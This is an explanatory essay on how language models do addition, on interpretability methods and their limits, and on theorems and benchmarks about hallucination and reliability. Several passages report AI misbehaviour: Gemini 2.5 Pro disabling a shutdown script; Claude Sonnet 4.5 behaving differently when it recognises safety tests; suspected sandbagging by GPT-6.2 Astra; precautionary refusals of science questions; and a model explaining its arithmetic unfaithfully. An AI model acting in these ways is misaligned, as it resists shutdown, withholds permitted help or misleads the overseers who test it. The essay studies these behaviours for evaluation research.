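In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it in case studies. The main model studied was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

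One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers analysed "features" instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few features from a very large set. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Anthropic used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, which takes in the residual stream and predicts what the feed-forward layers will add to it. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

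To build an attribution graph, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with the features, add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and hold the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. The total influence on each feature is then the sum of the individual influences. If one feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to another has a weight of 1.5, the arrow between them has a value of 3. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps the most influential ones, and people group and label the remaining features.

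For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit, and this activates "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. The estimate of size can be wrong by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer, and no part of the model has to carry a 1.

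Because the graph describes a substitute network, the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reversing "_6 + _9" spread the answer over about five numbers. The interventions therefore confirm that the two paths are largely separate, but the exact answers don't always match the expected ones.

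When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Claude's explanation is therefore not evidence of how it found the answer.

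The "_6 + _9" feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. Replacing the feature with "_9 + _9" changed the prediction to 1998. Another example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. Nikankin's and Kantamneni's prompts were all explicit calculations, so they could not have revealed this reuse.

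Ameisen and colleagues also argue that the model needs features for combinations of digits. With attention fixed, the input to a feature at the "=" sign is a sum f(a) + g(b), with one term for each number, and the feature is active when this sum is above some threshold, say zero. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive, and so is their total. But the total is also the sum of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these is positive. The feature must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

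So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step. The "_6 + _9" feature doesn't have this problem. If it is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, it must also be active for 36 + 29 or 16 + 59, but the numbers in those sums also end in 6 and 9. This small impossibility result agrees with what the experimenters found, but it doesn't show that a model must use a table of digit pairs, because neurons that respond to waves could also supply the intermediate step.

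### Whether the accounts conflict

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model |
| Unit of explanation | Neurons | Directions in the internal vectors | Learned features |
| Coverage of addition | 91% of the top neurons fit a rule | Fitted waves keep about 75% of the top neurons' performance | No overall figure |
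| Main gap | Why some sums fail | How two helices become one | How the model decides where to attend |

The difference can't come only from the choice of models, since GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in two of the studies. Much of it comes from the unit of explanation. For example, a neuron whose input is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) receives 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron takes its input from the helix. Nikankin and colleagues might label it with a rule about the last digit of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their features looked like Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons, and they regard their two paths as high- and low-precision versions of the clock.

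Accounts still differ on how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. In the clock algorithm, one operation handles every pair of numbers, because angles add the same way everywhere on a circle. In Anthropic's account, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, with separate features for separate pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step, so they can't rule out a memorised table. Anthropic's tool might cut a smooth operation into pieces that look like table entries, because it describes everything using features that are either active or not. Ameisen and colleagues say their way of dividing up the computation is not guaranteed to be the simplest.

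They also found features that waves don't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 95. This is evidence that the helix is an incomplete account and that the model also uses narrow rules. As with the small XOR networks, more than one explanation may pass the tests that researchers have run. Researchers could distinguish between explanations by disabling whatever handles a particular pair of digits and checking which sums fail. The failures should be limited to sums with those last digits if the model uses a table, and spread much more widely if it uses a rotation.

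The dispute is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues contrast a collection of rules with a robust algorithm that would work for any numbers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark call the clock an algorithm even though it covers only sums of numbers below 100. The theory of counting programs predicts that transformers trained on short sums in the usual format will fail on longer ones, and the trained models did fail. None of the three accounts contradicts that prediction. A method that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit works for two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to within 5 in several billion.

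### Evidence from 2026

These models are all old now, and research on newer ones hasn't produced an agreed account. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. Many researchers still study Llama, whose weights are public. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, though arithmetic modulo the length of the cycle might seem more natural. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) finds directions for digits with a rotational structure, which is closer to the helix.

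*Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, reviews several related findings. Models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a number such as 347 is a single token. Wave-like representations of numbers appear in several model families, which makes it less likely that they are a quirk of GPT-J. For sums of numbers with around ten digits, the typical mistake is an error of one, which occurs when noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across a boundary between digits. GPT-J's errors of ten on two-digit sums had a different cause, so an explanation of short sums may not apply to long ones, even in the same model.

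### What a faithfulness score measures

Nikankin and colleagues' score of 0.96 depends on how they disabled the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much such choices matter. Their main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled.

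The original paper reported 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. These are the choices they varied:

- The replacement value can be a component's average over other prompts, or its activity on one particular other prompt.
- Researchers can disable whole components or only the connections between them.
- They can do so at every position in the text, or only at those where the circuit says a component is inactive.

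The order of averaging also affects the percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit alone does so by 3 and by 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between individual prompts, so a circuit could match the model well on average but poorly on many prompts.

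A circuit can score above 100% when it leaves out a part of the model that works against the right answer. There is also often no neutral way to disable a component. Replacing it with zeros removes everything it carries, while replacing it with an average keeps whatever is the same on all the prompts. Nikankin and colleagues took averages over arithmetic prompts, which supplied the information that the answer should be a number. With zeros, their circuit would have had to compute that too.

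Miller and colleagues showed that whether a component counts as part of a circuit can depend on how it is ablated. They used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the right circuit should have been beyond dispute. In one of them, a connection carries only information about position. Replacing its activity with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with activity from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Faithfulness scores therefore need to be reported with the ablation method, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. The seven earlier papers they surveyed all used different procedures.

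It is also unclear how much of a model's computation Anthropic's graphs cover. When the largest transcoder fully replaced the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model, the resulting network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, those to which the model assigned a probability above 80%. The correction terms in an attribution graph force its output to match the original model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. One layer after an intervention, the effects on the substitute network resembled those on the real model, but the differences grew over further layers.

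Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate is an impression, not a measured rate, but researchers rarely report how often their method fails. Given this estimate, a clear account of 36 + 59 is no reason to expect an equally clear account of the next prompt.

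### The dispute over full understanding

Several tests have cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into its natural parts, as they were meant to. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in training. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, and the team cut back its research on them. The 2025 study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding them to a set of standard probing methods did not consistently improve results.

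Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether sparse autoencoders recovered them. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features an autoencoder finds are real. This also matters for attribution graphs, because transcoders are trained on a similar objective. It makes the interventions on Claude more important than the graph itself.

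Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. Probes, which need labelled examples of a concept, have an advantage on those tasks. Autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the "_6 + _9" feature in journal citations, which no one would have built a probe for.

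In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity, but learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team now wants each project to aim at a task with a measurable result that bears on safety. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

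The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, or even what most of its activity means. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simple vector.

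Sometimes researchers don't need to examine a model's internals to explain its behaviour. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

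Partial understanding is useful because it can answer a specific question even when most of the network remains unexplained. For example, the periodic scores in GPT-J explain why its addition errors are usually multiples of ten, although nobody knows how the model combines the two numbers. But that explanation doesn't rule out other errors, and safety cases often depend on ruling out failures.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, arguing that a mechanistic account makes it much easier to tell what is really going on. It points to recent progress towards simpler circuits with more rigorous tests of faithfulness, including work on networks with sparse connections. Some readers of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so demanding measurable results within weeks may exclude the most important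 discoveries. The post accepts that this might be true and that part of the field should keep pursuing basic questions, but it argues that too many researchers already do, because such questions are the most enjoyable.

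## False answers: what impossibility theorems and test results say about reliability

Knowing how a model adds two numbers does not tell us how often its other answers are false. Researchers call a plausible but false answer from a language model a hallucination. Journalists and scientists have cited several theorems as proof that no model can avoid hallucinating. The most cited theorem applies to every computer program and implies nothing about how often a model is wrong. Other results do concern the error rate, and ordinary tests measure it.

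### A truth chosen to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as any program that takes in text, always stops, and outputs text. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to each question, and say a model hallucinates if its answer differs from f's on at least one question. They prove that for every model there is a computable f on which it hallucinates.

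The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. List the models, list the questions, and write each model's answers in a row. With numbers as answers, the table might begin like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Truth f | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Each entry in the last row, f, is the diagonal answer plus 1, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. A program can compute f by running model i on question i and adding 1. Every model is wrong infinitely often if the true answer to question i instead differs from the answers of all the models from 0 to i. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on question 2 and every later question. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so more training does not prevent these errors.

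The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on learning from text. It would also apply to a pocket calculator if we defined the correct answer, f, as the calculator's answer plus 1. The calculator would be wrong on every sum, but only because of how we defined f. The theorem rules out a training method that works for every possible f. People who use a model care about one particular f, and the theorem allows a model to be right about all of it.

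Xu and colleagues list some real tasks that no program can do in every case, such as deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. But a program can avoid false answers on this task by sometimes answering "I don't know", and they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

Later papers often leave out these qualifications. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability" and concludes that models need outside help, such as document search. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with such help, because the model gets information about f from outside its training examples. That is right for a database that people fill with facts, but a model with a calculator is still a single program, so the diagonal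 argument still applies to it.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the rest has an error rate of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

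*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, whatever the correct answers are and however often each question comes up, there is a training method that brings the probability of a false answer as close to zero as one likes, given enough training data. The method stores the question-and-answer pairs from training and returns an empty text for any other question. As the training data grow, a new question is more likely to be among the stored pairs.

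The theorem assumes that every training answer is correct and that later questions come from the same source as the training questions. It can also require an impractical amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, the formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples, and the paper shows that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language. The paper argues that if a model's false answers are frequent enough to matter, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate of almost zero. It uses memorising to support this argument and does not propose it as a practical method.

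Theorists have begun to study the error rate itself. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers a program that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce correct strings of its own. The paper proves that the program can succeed on some collections of languages only if it is allowed a higher error rate, and that on others an opponent can prevent it from ever producing a correct string. These are worst-case results about abstract languages, so they don't give a rate for any chatbot.

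### The argument from running time

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) start from a real limit on transformers. On an input of N tokens, attention takes about N²d operations, where d is the length of each token's vector. They measured one small Llama model and found that it performs the same number of operations, about 109 billion, on any input of 17 tokens, however hard the question. They argue that a model can't have done a task that needs more operations than the model performs. They conclude that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt of length N contains a task of size n, smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more.

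But the count covers only one pass through the network, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes. The Llama model performs about 6 billion operations per token, so writing 1,000 tokens of working takes about 60 times as many operations as reading the question. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

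Two of the paper's examples fail even when the model writes out no intermediate steps. One is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ operations by the usual method. The prompt has to contain the matrices' 2n² entries, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The other is counting the strings of k tokens that can be made from n different tokens. The answer is nᵏ, but Sikka and Sikka treat finding it as being as slow as listing every string.

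Sikka and Sikka expect reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, to have the same limits. One reason they give is that each step still takes little computation, but that is equally true of the steps of any computer. The other is that models can't write enough steps for many tasks, and for some tasks this is correct. Finding the shortest route through 20 cities by comparing every route means checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them, and no model will write that much. But a model could write and run a short program that uses a better method. Sikka and Sikka also say that systems combining a model with other components can do more.

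A shortage of steps also doesn't force a model to give a false answer, because it can instead output that the task is unfinished. Sikka and Sikka use "hallucination" so broadly that it includes correct answers reached without carrying out the task.

Written steps help on easy tasks too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give just the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Counting letters takes very little computation, so limits on running time can't explain DeepSeek-V3's mistakes.

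### How many outputs a prompt can produce

A theorem about what models can't do is more useful if it gives a number that an experiment can check. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves such a theorem by counting prompts.

Suppose a prompt consists of m vectors with d numbers each. The vectors can be anything within a distance r of zero, including vectors that match no word. The model's arithmetic has a limited precision ε, so it can't tell apart two prompts that are closer together than that. The number of prompts it can distinguish is then at most

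(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

If the model always picks the most probable next token, each distinguishable prompt leads to one output. But a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ sequences of length n. Once n is greater than

m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

there are more sequences than prompts, so no prompt produces some of them. With d = 1,000, 1 + 2r/ε = 1,000 and V = 50,000, the threshold is 638 tokens for each prompt vector. Beyond it, every extra token divides the share of sequences within reach by 50,000, so ten tokens past the threshold at most about one sequence in 10⁴⁷ is left.

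Meyer and colleagues tested this with a procedure called cramming. They froze a trained model, chose a target text, and used gradient descent to search for m vectors that make the model reproduce the text exactly. They tried this on models from four families, using book passages and random tokens. For a given m, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. In the model they report in most detail, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to m, as the theory predicts.

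The predicted threshold was 8 to 20 times the measured one, depending on the model. Measuring which vectors the models use, and allowing for some tokens being easier to produce than others, reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8. These figures are for passages from books. The gap is wider for random strings, which stopped working at shorter lengths, even though almost all of the sequences that the theorem counts are random. Some of the gap may come from the search, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists. Still, the theory predicts the shape of the curve, and its position to within about a factor of ten, from a few properties of the model.

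Their second theorem makes a stronger assumption about precision and shows that a transformer has only a finite number of possible outputs across prompts of all lengths. To illustrate this, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed from model to model, then dropped abruptly.

This is weak evidence for the theorem, because its threshold is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens with the numbers in the example above. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test to future work. The first theorem doesn't explain the failures either, because a prompt that contains the string to be copied gets longer as the string does. The theory of counting programs predicts that transformers fail to copy strings longer than those in training, and this prediction doesn't rely on the number of possible outputs.

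The theorem also has little to do with truth. Nearly all the unreachable sequences are gibberish, and a counting argument can't identify any of them, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether a prompt exists that makes a model write a particular dangerous text.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues give a theory of how often a base model should be expected to be wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The theory compares writing true statements with recognising them.

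Mix true statements from the training source with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model to sort them. If there are E possible false statements, count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The two kinds of sorting mistake both imply that the model writes falsehoods:

- If the test accepts 10% of the false statements, each of them has a probability above 1/E. The model therefore writes one of them at least 10% of the time.
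- If the test rejects 10% of the true statements, about 10% of what the model writes also has a probability below the threshold, provided the model is calibrated. There are too few true statements to fill that 10%, so most of it is false.

Together these give

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − T/E − δ

where T is the number of true statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. For birthdays, T/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

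No model can sort true birthdays from false ones for people it has never read about. The theory uses a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how often such people come up. The share of examples that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. Suppose the training text states Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten statements appear only once, so the estimated chance is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

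A base model trained on a large dataset with the same share should give false birthdays about 20% of the time. The exact lower bound subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that share, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 it is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

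The 20% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so that knowing some of them is no help with the others.
- There is only one way to state each fact, and the training text contains no errors.
- People ask about each fact as often as it comes up in training.
- The model is calibrated and can't look anything up.

Kalai and colleagues say that breaking the second assumption would probably raise the error rate. But a model can avoid the bound, most simply by being uncalibrated. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

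Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on how we define a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala, in an earlier version of the theory, defined a fact as anything the training source might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true.

### Grading and current rates of false answers

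Even if base models can learn to answer "I don't know", later training doesn't reliably teach them to do so. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

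Suppose two models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. One declines the remaining 30, and the other guesses and gets 3 right. If only correct answers count, the guesser scores higher, 73 to 70, despite giving 27 false answers. Deducting a point for each false answer lowers its score to 46, below the first model's 70.

One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and no answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. The arithmetic is certain, but it only describes incentives. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading and how much from other parts of training.

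Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, already penalises false answers. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Subtracting 67 from 79 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

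The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of false answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, is a very small model, had the third lowest, 8%. A model that can answer very few questions can still get a low rate by declining nearly all the others, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

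When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so comparing the scores understates the year's improvement. Models don't seem to have improved by memorising test questions, because across 86 models, scores on the published questions differed from those on the secret ones by only 0.2 points on average. The impossibility theorems did not change in that time. The questions are deliberately hard, so 12% is not an estimate of how often the model is wrong in everyday use.

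### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures. Statisticians therefore say the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

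After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean trials, and a single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies to a tiny network and to the largest language model. It also takes little computation. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, testing 64 random lists without finding a mistake gives about the same bound as the cubic proof, although with a 5% risk that the bound is wrong. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that verifying a transformer can be as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, so testing is usually the only choice for large models.

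### When the 3/n rule fails

The trials have to be independent, and test questions often aren't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar prompts. If similar prompts tend to fail together, answering all 544 correctly could be equivalent to passing as few as 136 independent trials, which would raise the bound from 0.55% to 2.2%.

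No model got every question right. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got only 85.8% of the families entirely right. This drop is roughly what we would expect if a model's mistakes were scattered at random, since 0.97⁴ is 0.885. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

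The trials also have to resemble actual use. Suppose a model fails on half the questions about one rare disease, and 1 in 10,000 test questions is about that disease. Its failure rate on the test is 1 in 20,000, so it has an 86% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. In a clinic where a tenth of the questions are about the disease, it fails 5% of the time.

The software around a model can matter just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a precaution. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions was 93% when an older model answered the ones it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. A test result therefore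 applies to a model together with its set-up, and a user with a different set-up can't rely on it.

Attackers cause a worse problem, because they choose their inputs. A prompt that comes up by chance once in a billion uses will almost certainly not appear in 3,000 tests, or even in 3 million. Someone who searches for such a prompt may still find it, and can then use it every time and share it. The failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show how hard that search is. Testers can hire people to attack the model, but a failed attack shows only that those people didn't find a way in with the time and methods they had.

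The rule also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests until researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of trying to please AI graders and of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can), though this is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If a model does act differently when it detects a test, a million clean trials are no better than a thousand, because they all sample the wrong behaviour.

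Developers can avoid this by sampling answers from real use and grading them afterwards, so that the model has no test to detect. The 3/n rule then applies to the period the sample came from. This doesn't protect the people who received false answers in that period, and someone still has to identify the false answers.
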